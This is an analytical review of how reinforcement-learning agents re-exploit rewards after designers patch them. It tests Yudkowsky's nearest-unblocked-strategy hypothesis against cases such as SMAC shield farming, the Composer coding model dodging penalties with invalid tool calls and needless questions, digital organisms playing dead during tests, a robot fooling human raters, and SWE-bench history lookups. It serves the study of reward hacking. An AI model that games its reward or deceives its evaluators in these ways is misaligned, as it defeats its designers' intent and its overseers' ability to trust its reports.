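# What practitioners' reports of reward debugging can show about how optimizers respond to patches

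## What is a patch-and-reexploit sequence supposed to show?

Reward debugging is the repeated correction of the score that guides a learning agent, usually after the agent has found a way to earn the score without doing the job. It is routine in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent (such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program) tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the total reward collected over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the designer's intentions affect it only as far as the reward function expresses them.

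For a walking robot, the reward function is typically a weighted sum of many small terms. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot with five reward terms, including one for matching the commanded speed and one for lifting the feet clear of the ground, and fourteen penalty terms for things such as jerky actions, slipping feet, and a thigh or calf touching something. Designers mostly arrive at such sums by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of how the rewards in eight publications on self-driving cars were designed. In all eight cases, the designers said they had written a linear sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the learned policy looked satisfactory.

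A reward for success alone gives an agent little to learn from at the start of training, when success is rare. If reaching the goal earns one and everything else earns zero, all failed attempts have the same return, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so a near miss scores no better than random movement. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes the same difficulty for real robots that handle objects. Designers therefore use a reward that the agent can earn more often. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a computer game in which winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents win so rarely that researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead, which rises with each monster killed and each level descended. In a 2021 competition,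 many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a designer can add one kind of reward without changing which policy is best. Let φ assign a number to every state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number at or just below one that makes later rewards count for less. The designer may add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and only −φ of the starting state remains, provided φ is zero where episodes end. All policies that start from the same state therefore get the same total bonus, so their ranking does not change. The paper traces some well-known "bugs" in reward design to additions that lack this form.

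If the unwanted behaviour has the highest return, a penalty that stops it must change which policy is best. A guarantee that the best policy stays the same therefore does not cover such a penalty.

### One sequence, step by step

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Peter Krcah's attempt to breed simulated creatures that jump. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which copies and mutates the highest scorers. This is not reinforcement learning, but in both cases the designer writes a scoring function, runs the search and looks at what it produces.

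Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. The search produced creatures that jumped, but occasionally it also produced a tall tower that stood still, since a tower's centre of gravity starts high. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest, so a motionless tower no longer scored well. Some creatures now scored far better than the earlier jumpers. When Krcah watched them, they were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

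The motionless tower is an exploit, meaning a behaviour that earns high return without doing what the designer intended. The new measure is a patch, meaning any change to the reward or the environment meant to stop an observed exploit, most often an added penalty term. The somersault is a re-exploit, and the whole series, including any further patches, is a patch-and-reexploit sequence.

Even this small example can be interpreted in two ways. Both creatures benefit from being tall, so the somersaulting pole could be seen as the old tower with movement added. Alternatively, Krcah could have made a separate mistake in each of the two measures.

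### The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument

People who collect such stories often treat them as examples of a general pattern. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, which is about teaching an AI from example patches, cites Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when rule changes blocked a strategy, it several times found another close to it.

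The general claim, called the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis, comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment. Suppose that X scores best by some criterion, and a designer adds a penalty P meant to exclude everything in X. The next-best option may then be X′, the thing most similar to X that does not trigger P.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has the goal of human happiness and plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it looks for a drug that is not on the list. They exclude all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans a separate machine to do the drugging, then payments to humans who will do it, then an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Round i has a utility function U<sub>i</sub> (the counterpart of a reward function) with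 an undesirable optimum X<sub>i</sub>. The programmers add a penalty P<sub>i</sub>, which gives U<sub>i+1</sub>, and for a while the result looks acceptable. Then the AI's range of options widens, and the new optimum X<sub>i+1</sub> differs from X<sub>i</sub> by the smallest adjustment that evades P<sub>i</sub>. An earlier wording of the entry, which survives on the forum LessWrong, explains that this happens without any hidden motive, because ruling out the top-ranked solution promotes the next in the ranking, which is similar to it.

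The argument has conditions.

- There must be a search that continues when one option closes and that judges the remaining options by the same criterion. Whatever made X score well will then tend to make X′ score well too.
- The space of strategies must be wide. In noughts and crosses a designer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is almost the centre. Nobody can draw up that kind of list for drugs, or for the ways a jointed body can throw itself about.
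- The patch must be narrower than the designer's intent. In chess a programmer can state exactly which positions count as a win, and so has no need of endless patches to say what winning means.

Robot reward design meets these conditions fairly well, but it differs from Yudkowsky's story in one respect. In the story, each new misbehaviour follows a growth in the AI's abilities, whereas a designer who patches a walking robot's reward usually retrains the same robot in the same simulator with the same algorithm. Robot cases are therefore evidence about what happens when a search resumes after a patch, but much weaker evidence about what happens as optimizers get stronger. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) raises the worry that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

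Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied under the Arbital entry that people seem unlikely ever to build an advanced system that maximises X minus some ad hoc penalties, because the design looks "totally doomed". He may well be right about advanced systems, but an ordinary robot reward with fourteen penalty terms has more or less this design, which is why robot designers' experience is relevant.

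The word "may" in Yudkowsky's formulation is important, because whether an optimizer moves to a close variant of the forbidden behaviour depends on how return is distributed over behaviours and on how the search moves. Neither follows from the idea of maximisation alone. If the forbidden behaviour had a return of 100, the closest variant that escapes the penalty has 90, and exploiting an unrelated flaw in the reward has 95, an optimizer that reliably finds the best remaining policy will exploit the unrelated flaw. If the close variant had a return of 98 instead, the same optimizer would choose it. A search that continues from the old policy in small steps might settle on the close variant even at 90, because it never reaches the alternative.

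### Four claims that need different evidence

A patch-and-reexploit sequence can serve as evidence for at least four different things, and writers who cite one do not always separate them.

At minimum, a patch-and-reexploit sequence is meant to show that exploits can recur after patches, and one well-documented sequence is enough to prove this. Estimating the re-exploit rate, the share of patches after which another exploit appears, requires data on the patches that worked as well as those that failed. Theory gives some reason to expect that flaws will remain. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected return under the true reward. The paper proves that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, this is possible only if one of the two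 rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. Practically every substitute reward is therefore exploitable in principle, though the theorem does not establish whether a particular training run will reach the exploit.

The word "nearest" adds a stronger claim, that the new exploit resembles the old one. Two exploits that sound alike when described are weak support for this, because any two ways of cheating at jumping will have something in common. A proper test needs a measure of similarity fixed in advance and some knowledge of which other exploits were available. Exploits can also recur without resembling each other. A companion entry to Yudkowsky's, *patch resistant*, gives two separate reasons why patches fail. One is the familiar reason that the next-best action is liable to be very similar to the blocked one. The other is that the intended goal has many independent parts,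 so a simple reward almost always peaks in the wrong place and each correction moves the peak to some new extreme. Its example is an AI with the goal of more smiling, which goes from pinning people's lips into a smile, to heroin, to genetic modification, to a simulated world for everyone. The AI keeps finding new exploits, but each is quite different from the last.

To show that new exploits keep appearing after patches, a sequence must be long, and it must end for some reason other than the designer running out of patience. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm stacked all the atoms on a single point. The physicists patched their energy model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration, so we can't tell whether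 a second patch would have been the last. Evidence from other kinds of system is mixed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated auditor that searches for exploits in tests used to grade AI agents, with a round of patches after each search. On the more carefully designed tests, three rounds removed most of the problems. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for high-scoring strategies under simulated regulations and turned each successful loophole into a new written rule. In five simulations that ran for a hundred rounds, loopholes kept accumulating to the end, although the best scores mostly came early.

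The last claim is that later exploits are harder to notice. It is the most worrying of the four, and designers' stories are least able to support it because designers can only report exploits that someone has noticed. Testing it requires a way to detect exploits that doesn't depend on the designer's attention. Liu and colleagues did observe something similar late in their long runs, when low-scoring outputs often kept the mechanism of an earlier loophole but used language that looked more compliant. But their model could read the patches and echo their wording. A walking robot never sees the text of its penalty terms, so if its exploits become harder to notice, there must be another cause.

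### The rival reading

A simpler explanation of the same reports is that a reward function contains many unrelated flaws and practitioners find them one at a time. Software also contains many unrelated bugs, so a programmer who fixes one and then hits another does not usually conclude that the program moved to the nearest remaining bug.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contains the ideas behind this reading but rejects part of it. The paper compares reward flaws to bugs in code, arguing that a workable hack is more likely to exist when the agent and its available strategies are more complicated. It also describes the view that individual hacks "have little in common" and merely reflect mistakes by individual designers, but argues that hacks have general causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only in part. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess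 can close its eyes. This is a reasonable objection to treating every flaw as one designer's mistake, but it gives little support to the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis, because a shared cause can produce similar exploits across many projects without making consecutive exploits in any one project alike.

Direct searches suggest that rewards contain flaws that ordinary training does not exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its developers used a separate agent to attack the programming tasks on which they trained the language model. The agent found many exploit paths that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. They continued the search until the agent could find no more. Since the clean-up had already closed some routes, a few of the new paths may have been close variants of old ones. Still, the result is consistent with most of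 the flaws having been there from the start.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If unrelated flaws are the whole explanation, the new exploit should be no more like the old one than any other available exploit is, and the number of exploits should shrink as the designer fixes them, unless the patches themselves add flaws. Under the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis, the similarity should exceed that baseline because of which behaviors the patch blocked and which it left open. Both readings may be true of different steps in one sequence. The order of events cannot decide between them, because the new exploit may have earned reward all along, but less than an earlier exploit did, or it may earn reward only because of the patch.

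### What a designer's report records

Most of the evidence from robotics consists of remarks that designers make while explaining something else. In a typical example, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz write that earlier training attempts produced a policy that hit the joint limits for a single timestep, so they added a large penalty. Penalties on thigh and calf contact improved on earlier attempts and stopped the calves from scraping the ground when the robot walked backwards. These details are useful for building a walking robot, but they leave large gaps as a record of how an optimizer responds to patches. The paper does not give the order of the changes, the number of attempts, or what the policy did immediately after each penalty was added. It is also unclear whether these behaviors were exploits, since a policy that scrapes its calves may be collecting extra reward by doing so or may just be walking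 badly.

A report of this kind exists only because someone noticed the behaviour, judged it worth patching, and then thought it worth a sentence in a paper about something else. A somersaulting pole is easier to notice than a slightly odd gait that scores well. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers in their field tend to treat such episodes as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, and that most of the stories have circulated only by word of mouth. Researchers are even less likely to describe a patch that simply worked, which may appear only as one more line in a table of penalties.

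Designers also interpret what they report. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), the researchers rewarded a program for proposing crystal structures that look stable when compared with known materials. As a patch, they neither rewarded nor penalized structures with too few known materials for a fair comparison. "Abstention created the next exploit", they write, because the program drifted into the region where it could not be penalized. This explanation is plausible and more specific than most. But "created" is a causal claim, and supporting it requires comparing the program's behavior in that region after the patch with how it behaved, or would have behaved, there under the pre-patch reward.

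## What do the published stories record?

A story about a patched reward is useful as evidence only if it records what the exploit was, what the designer changed, what the agent did next, and how we know the order of these events. It also matters whether training restarted from scratch or continued from the existing policy (a warm start), because a search that starts near the old exploit is more likely to end near it. A new exploit might also have appeared without the patch. Ruling this out requires a comparison run, in which the same agent trains for equally long on the unpatched reward.

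### How the 2026 collection gathered its stories

*AI Finds A Way*, the source of the NetHack example above, is the largest recent collection of such stories. In this sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes about the work of more than 100 researchers. They count 16 as new, though several of these mix published material with a few new details. The scientists who did the work told most of the 16, and the other 10 came from interviews, blog posts and papers.

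Dharna and colleagues found the stories by posting a call on social media and through their own networks, and by writing to researchers who had already told them such stories, for instance over drinks at a conference. The call asked for a quick summary and included a sample anecdote as a guide to length, detail and "surprise factor". They asked anyone who knew a story second-hand to suggest someone who could tell it first-hand. They also asked some contributors to clarify their stories, and promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final version. The paper puts the researchers' own words in block quotations.

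This protects well against stories that never happened or were exaggerated in retelling, but less well against mistakes about the order of events. Contributors were not asked for training logs, dated code or saved policies, and a researcher who clearly remembers what an agent did several years ago may be much less sure what the team had changed the week before. Only two of the stories, one about StarCraft and one about a game of hide-and-seek, describe an exploit, a patch and then another exploit.

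### StarCraft: which exploit came first?

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II for testing how well agents learn to cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit in one army and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, commands the other army. A battle ends when either army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the learning agents.

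Researchers can choose between two rewards. The sparse reward is one point for a win and minus one for a defeat. The shaped reward, which is the default, also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, so that agents can learn something from battles they lose.

One of the two exploits, shield farming, depends on the reward for damage. Units of the game's Protoss race have shields that absorb damage and slowly regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover before attacking again, collecting reward for the damage each time.

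Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's creators, described the other exploit. Rewards were going up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw units running out of the area where the learned policies controlled them. Control then went back to the game's built-in AI, which fought well enough to earn the reward.

Dharna and colleagues present these accounts as a sequence, writing that "once the shield-regeneration exploit was patched", the agents managed to break the simulator itself. That sentence is the only evidence for the order. Foerster places the runaway units in "the first experiments", which the team ran "without reward shaping". Neither Foerster nor Samvelyan, as quoted, mentions the other's exploit, and Samvelyan does not describe a patch.

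The remark about shaping is more informative than the word "first". Under the sparse reward, letting an enemy's shields recover earns nothing and uses up time in a battle that the agents lose if time runs out. The two exploits therefore belong to different versions of the reward, and at least three histories are possible:

- The team started with the sparse reward, found the runaway units and fixed that problem. It then added shaping to make learning easier, and shield farming appeared.
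- The team started with shaping, removed it to stop shield farming, and then found the runaway units.
- Team members tried both rewards at about the same time and found the exploits in separate runs.

Foerster's wording best fits the first history, in which shield farming comes after a patch but results from a later change that the team made for another reason.

The order also affects whether the case suggests that exploits become harder to notice. Under the sparse reward, return rises only when the agents win more often. The runaway units would therefore have improved the win rate, which is SMAC's main measure of success, and someone had to watch the battles to see that anything was wrong. Shield farming tends to lower the win rate, so it can show up on a graph. The exploits therefore became harder to notice after a patch if Dharna and colleagues have the order right, but easier if Foerster's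 wording is a better guide.

The 2019 paper does not settle the matter. Its descriptions of the rewards, battles and game settings mention neither exploit, although they do mention that Protoss shields regenerate. An appendix describes a change that could be a remedy for the runaway units. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back without orders when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the learning side modified units that neither pick their own targets nor respond to attacks. They say they did this to limit the influence of the game's AI, so that agents would explore tactics on their own. The instructions for building new battles in the released code, WhiRL's *SMAC*, also call for special units that never start an attack automatically.

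Dharna and colleagues describe the fix differently, as a change to the environment's boundary logic, which is not obviously the same thing as passive units. The team may have made both changes, or someone may have remembered one of them imprecisely. The paper presents the passive units as an ordinary design decision, so if they were a patch, a reader could not tell that an exploit had prompted them.

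### Did anyone patch the shield exploit?

There is also reason to doubt that the patch in the story ever reached the public version of SMAC. Zawalski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new algorithm on all fourteen battles and had trouble with one. In that battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are much stronger at close quarters. The agents soon won almost every time, but later their average return climbed quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

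Zawalski and colleagues conclude that the agents had apparently learned to keep the enemy alive to go on collecting reward for damage. They infer this partly from the curves, but the inference is reasonable. Shield farming would produce this divergence, and agents could easily discover it in this battle because the winning tactic, to shoot, retreat and shoot again, already gives the Zealots' shields some time to recover.

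*UneVEn* (2020), a paper about a different algorithm, describes the default reward in enough detail to show why farming increases the reward. At each step the code adds up the loss of health and shields across all enemy units, adds a bonus for any kills, and takes the absolute value of the total. Regeneration can make the total negative, which the absolute value turns into a positive reward.

Suppose a Zealot loses 10 shield points, recovers them while the agents hold their fire, and then loses them again. A signed reward would total 10 − 10 + 10 = 10, the net damage. A reward that counted only losses would total 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. The default reward totals 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 (before any rescaling), so the agents receive as much reward for each point the shield recovers as for each point they remove.

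The signed version resembles the additions that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, because gains and losses largely cancel over an episode. With the absolute value, they no longer cancel. Nothing in *UneVEn* suggests that the designers added the absolute value in response to an exploit, but if they did, their patch increased the reward for shield farming.

SMAC also has a setting that keeps the sign, which may be the patch that Dharna and colleagues had in mind. *UneVEn* compares this setting with the default. The setting normally adds a penalty for the learning side's own losses, but with that penalty's weight at zero, the two rewards differ only in the absolute value. On most maps, two standard algorithms did about equally well under either reward, and on some maps they did better without the absolute value. *UneVEn* suggests that the default may hurt learning by rewarding agents when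 enemy health goes up.

This experiment is the closest thing to a comparison run in the StarCraft case. But it measured how well the agents performed and did not count how often they farmed shields, and the explanation is only a hypothesis.

The issue was still visible several years later. *SMAClite* (2023), a lighter reimplementation of the benchmark, rewards agents for the health and shield points they remove. According to its description, the total reward can exceed the nominal maximum of 20 because of regeneration. The team may have patched shield farming in a private version, or the patch may be the optional setting. "Patched" may also have been just a convenient way to link the two anecdotes.

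SMAC is therefore good evidence that agents in one environment can find two quite different exploits, but poor evidence that closing one led agents to the other.

### Patches that seem to have worked

Some patches in the collection did end the exploit, at least within the period the story covers. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which useful rewards are rare. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The program kept shrunken copies of earlier screens and counted the current one as new if it differed from all of them by more than a threshold.

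At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing slightly different pictures. Whidden raised the threshold so that these small differences no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

In this case the order of events and the immediate result are both clear. The type of patch probably helped. Whidden changed what counted as new everywhere in the game, which dealt with all the animated scenery at once. A penalty for standing near those particular flowers might have sent the agent to other animated scenery.

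He calls this "the first reward function I implemented", which implies that there were others, but the anecdote ends before describing them. He also doesn't say whether he restarted training. The story shows that a patch can stop an exploit without immediately producing another, but not that the agent never found a new one.

Dharna and colleagues speculate that giving the agent descriptions of objects instead of raw pixels would have been a less effective fix, because the agent might have found new ways to trigger novelty among the descriptions. They report no attempt to test this predicted re-exploit.

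Another successful patch involved a real machine, a tokamak, which uses magnetic coils to confine extremely hot plasma for research on nuclear fusion. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues trained a policy to control the coils of a tokamak in Switzerland, and it held the plasma stable for two seconds. It did so with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again.

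The team removed those coils from the agent's action set and retrained the agent. According to Dharna and colleagues, the new policy controlled the plasma without the strain. The collection quotes Riedmiller on the exploit and the physicists' request, but describes the retraining in its own narration. It is unclear whether the team retrained the agent from scratch.

Unlike a penalty, this patch makes the unwanted action impossible. If the policy can't operate the coils at all, it can't misuse them in a slightly different way. Designers of walking robots seldom have this option, because a robot that lands on its knees also needs them to walk.

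In one published story, a language model wrote programming puzzles and added comments claiming that the puzzles required advanced skills. A second model, whose job was to label the puzzles by skill, repeated the claims. The researchers then showed the second model only the code, without the comments, so that it had to base its labels on what the program did.

In the other story, an automated search looked for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, but it also found prompts that led the scoring model to score safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares answers. Samvelyan, who also worked on this project, reports that the new judge was more resilient, but that doesn't establish how often the search could still find prompts that caused errors.

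### The robot that appeared to grasp

The published account of a better-known robot experiment, from 2017, ends with the patch. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the robot was closer to achieving its goal, and the learning system inferred a reward from their choices. One task was to grasp an object. The judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it had grasped it.

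The researchers wrote that they "addressed this particular problem" by adding visual cues to help the judges estimate depth. They do not describe what the robot did next. It may have learned to grasp, or found a pose that fooled people despite the cues. Nothing in the story supports the second outcome, though readers who already believe that exploits keep coming can easily imagine it.

The missing information about training is especially important here because the system learned its reward from judges' choices. The patch changed what the judges would see in future clips, but not the choices they had already made. Unless the researchers discarded the misleading choices or outweighed them with new ones, the system could have kept rewarding the old trick for some time. If a new pose had appeared in that period, it would have been hard to tell whether the depth cues had failed or the old choices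 were still affecting the reward.

### Composer: two ways to avoid a bad score

The Composer case includes a plausible re-exploit, and there is good reason to think that better records exist. Composer is a language model that writes and edits code in Cursor's products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on the reactions of real users. The company collects a large batch of interactions, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

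Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, which must be correctly formatted. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls in training as negative examples.

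Part of the reward also depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply if nobody intervened. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the change.

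Broken calls and questions both let the model avoid producing something that could get a bad score. If the model turned to questions because broken calls had stopped working, this would be a clear case of the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis. But Jackson and colleagues never state that one behaviour followed the other. They introduce the broken calls with "Originally" and the questions with "At one point", and they call the questions a "subtler version" of the same problem, which doesn't establish which came first. The model could have learned both during the same period, from two separate gaps in the reward.

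If the questions did come later, this would be a warm start, because each update modifies the model already in use. The new exploit would then have developed from a policy that had already learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor could probably check the order by marking the date of the tool-call fix on the article's graph of Composer's editing rate over time, which would show whether the rate began to fall before or after the fix. Even if it fell afterwards, that would not prove that the fix led to the new exploit, because users, their tasks and other parts of the system may also have changed between updates. Jackson and colleagues report no version of Composer that continued training without the fix.

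They also argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulated test does. These two examples limit that argument, because a broken tool call or an unnecessary question may well have annoyed a user, but in both cases the annoyance did not affect the reward.

### Ofria's digital organisms

In the fullest sequence in the two collections, reported by Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria wanted to study how populations of digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. These organisms are small computer programs, without neural networks, that copy themselves, mutate and compete. An organism could replicate faster by performing certain computing tasks, and faster replication would have confused the results.

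He therefore tested every mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a while and then started rising again. The isolated environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they looked slow, or even dead, during the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

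Ofria's first patch was to give the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but Lehman and colleagues report that replication rates kept improving. The organisms now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed such a task half of the time had an even chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task later. Ofria solved the problem with his next patch, which tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

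This is much better evidence for a re-exploit than the StarCraft story. The account gives the order of both exploits and both patches, and the random strategy was the one that still worked once the organisms could no longer recognise the test. Both exploits also depend on appearing slow during the test. The sequence ended when Ofria stopped relying on a separate test and began to measure replication where it actually took place, so the case does not support the idea that exploits go on forever.

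The account does not make clear whether Ofria applied the first patch to a population that had already evolved to play dead or to a new one. The random strategy may have developed from the ability to play dead if he kept the existing population, but if he started with a new one, the organisms found a second way past the test from scratch. The account also reports no parallel population without the patch.

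Dharna and colleagues retell this story in their own collection and compare it to a language model that commented on being tested. They include only the part about playing dead, so someone who read only their version would not learn about the re-exploit or the patch that finally worked.

### Penalties for a walking robot

Robot papers often list several penalties, but a list alone doesn't show that the designers added each one after the robot exploited the previous patch. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz do not give the order in which they added the penalties for their four-legged robot. They could have written the whole list in one afternoon, after watching a clumsy robot and noting everything it did wrong.

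The anecdotes are less technical, but most at least connect a particular exploit to a particular change. The table lists what each account documents, with "Not stated" where the published account does not give the information.

| Account | Exploit | Patch | What happened next | Is the order documented? | Restart or warm start? | Comparison run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | Shield farming; units leaving the controlled area | Shields: not described. Runaway units: a change to boundary logic | Uncertain | No, the accounts conflict | Not stated | None for either patch; *UneVEn* compared two reward settings |
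| Pokémon Red | Staying near animated scenery | Higher threshold for novelty | The agent explored the map | Yes | Not stated | None reported |
| Tokamak | Stabilising plasma with coils meant for another purpose | Removal of those coils from the available actions | Stable control without the strain | Yes | Retrained, starting point not stated | None reported |
| Puzzle writer | Comments that misled the labelling model | Labelling model saw only the code | Labels had to rest on the code | Yes | Not stated | None reported |
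| Search for unsafe answers | Prompts that misled the scoring model | A judge that compares answers | More resilient, according to Samvelyan | Yes | Not stated | None reported |
| Grasping robot | Hand placed between camera and object | Depth cues for the judges | Not stated | Yes, as far as the patch | Not stated | None reported |
| Composer | Broken tool calls; evasive questions | Broken calls counted as negative examples; an unspecified reward change | Not stated for the calls; the team aimed to stabilise editing | Within each case, but not between them | Warm start | None reported |
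| Digital organisms | Playing dead during a test | Random test inputs, then tracking of each lineage | A random strategy after the first patch; success after the second | Yes | Not stated | None reported |
| Four-legged robot | Joint-limit strikes and leg contact, possibly not exploits | Added penalties | Less scraping of the calves | No | Not stated | None reported |

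## What do papers and codebases leave out, and how does selection bias the rest?

Research papers often don't mention that a reward had an earlier version, although almost every reward has one and anecdotes usually mention it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. A typical published reward is therefore the last of a series, and any patches and re-exploits happened in earlier versions.

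We can't tell from the survey how many of those versions contained an exploit. A designer may change a weight because the robot learns too slowly or its gait looks ugly. Trial and error creates many opportunities for patch-and-reexploit sequences, but we can't infer from it how often they occur.

The review of self-driving rewards by Bradley Knox and colleagues, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, points the same way, though its evidence is narrower than later citations suggest. In correspondence with Knox and colleagues, authors reported using trial and error for eight of the 19 publications reviewed. Knox and colleagues only suspect it for the other 11, but Booth and colleagues cite the review as finding that all the surveyed publications used it.

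Many papers do not even give the final reward in full. Knox and colleagues closely checked 10 of the 19 publications for the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one paper described all four thoroughly, and for the other nine they had to ask the authors. These details affect the return. If a car loses a fixed amount of reward at every step, halving the step length doubles the penalty for the same drive. Without these details, a reader cannot re-score a recorded behaviour, that is, compute what it would have earned under an earlier or later version of the reward.

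Papers often omit the return too. Eight of the ten papers used rewards that clearly included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the middle of the lane, but only three of the eight reported the return of their trained policies. Without that figure, a reader who learns that a car often crashed can't tell whether crashing earned a high return, which would make it an exploit, or whether the car had learned badly.

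### Flaws that survive tuning

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards. They suggest that the designers would have found any such loophole through trial and error and tuned the reward to avoid it. If so, the papers contain few exploits because the designers patched them before publication, and counting exploits in these papers would show very little about how often exploits had occurred.

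The one learned loophole they identify is mild. Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing game with a reward for staying near the centre of the track, and reported in their paper that the car stayed there even when a different line would have been faster. The loophole probably lasted until publication because the car still drove reasonably well.

Tuning can also miss flaws that the trained policy never displays. Knox and colleagues compared an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate the undiscounted return of both trips, and in seven of those nine, the reward function gave the crash the higher return.

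This does not mean that seven cars learned to crash on purpose, since a completed trip presumably earned more than either alternative, and a car that learned well had no reason to settle for crashing. The wrong preference stayed in the reward because ordinary training never exposed it. If a later change to the task made trips harder to complete, the flaw might start to affect the car's behavior, which would look to the designer like a new exploit.

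Few tools exist for finding such flaws systematically. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also about self-driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward apart from eight manual checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. One check is whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which the review considers impractical to verify by hand for a task as complicated as driving. The usual test is still to watch the trained policy, and the result depends on the training set-up.

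Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward function's performance depends on the training set-up. In their small grid world, an agent must find food and water, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and should spend as much time as possible not hungry. They trained agents on thousands of candidate reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. They also asked 30 experts to design a reward for this world, and most fitted it to their own choice of algorithm or settings.

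These experiments measured performance and did not count exploits, but they are still a reason to be cautious about any reward that seems free of exploits, because its designers probably checked it with one algorithm and one set of parameters. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train for longer once they have chosen a final reward. An exploit that takes a long time to learn could then appear only after tuning ends.

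### Exploits listed without an order

Technical reports on language models are sometimes more open about exploits than robot papers, but they rarely describe a sequence of exploits and patches. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives half a page to an exploit in SWE-bench, a test in which a model repairs real bugs in public software. Each task comes with a packaged copy of the software. The project history in some official copies still contained later changes, including the correct repair, so a model could look up the answer.

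Xiaomi switched to corrected copies for evaluation and cleaned its own training tasks in the same way. It also plotted how often a model tried the trick, by searching the model's attempts for commands such as one that lists the full history. But that model was Qwen3-32B, trained on the uncorrected copies. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi writes only that it repeatedly confirmed the absence of reward hacking, without giving a count or describing the check.

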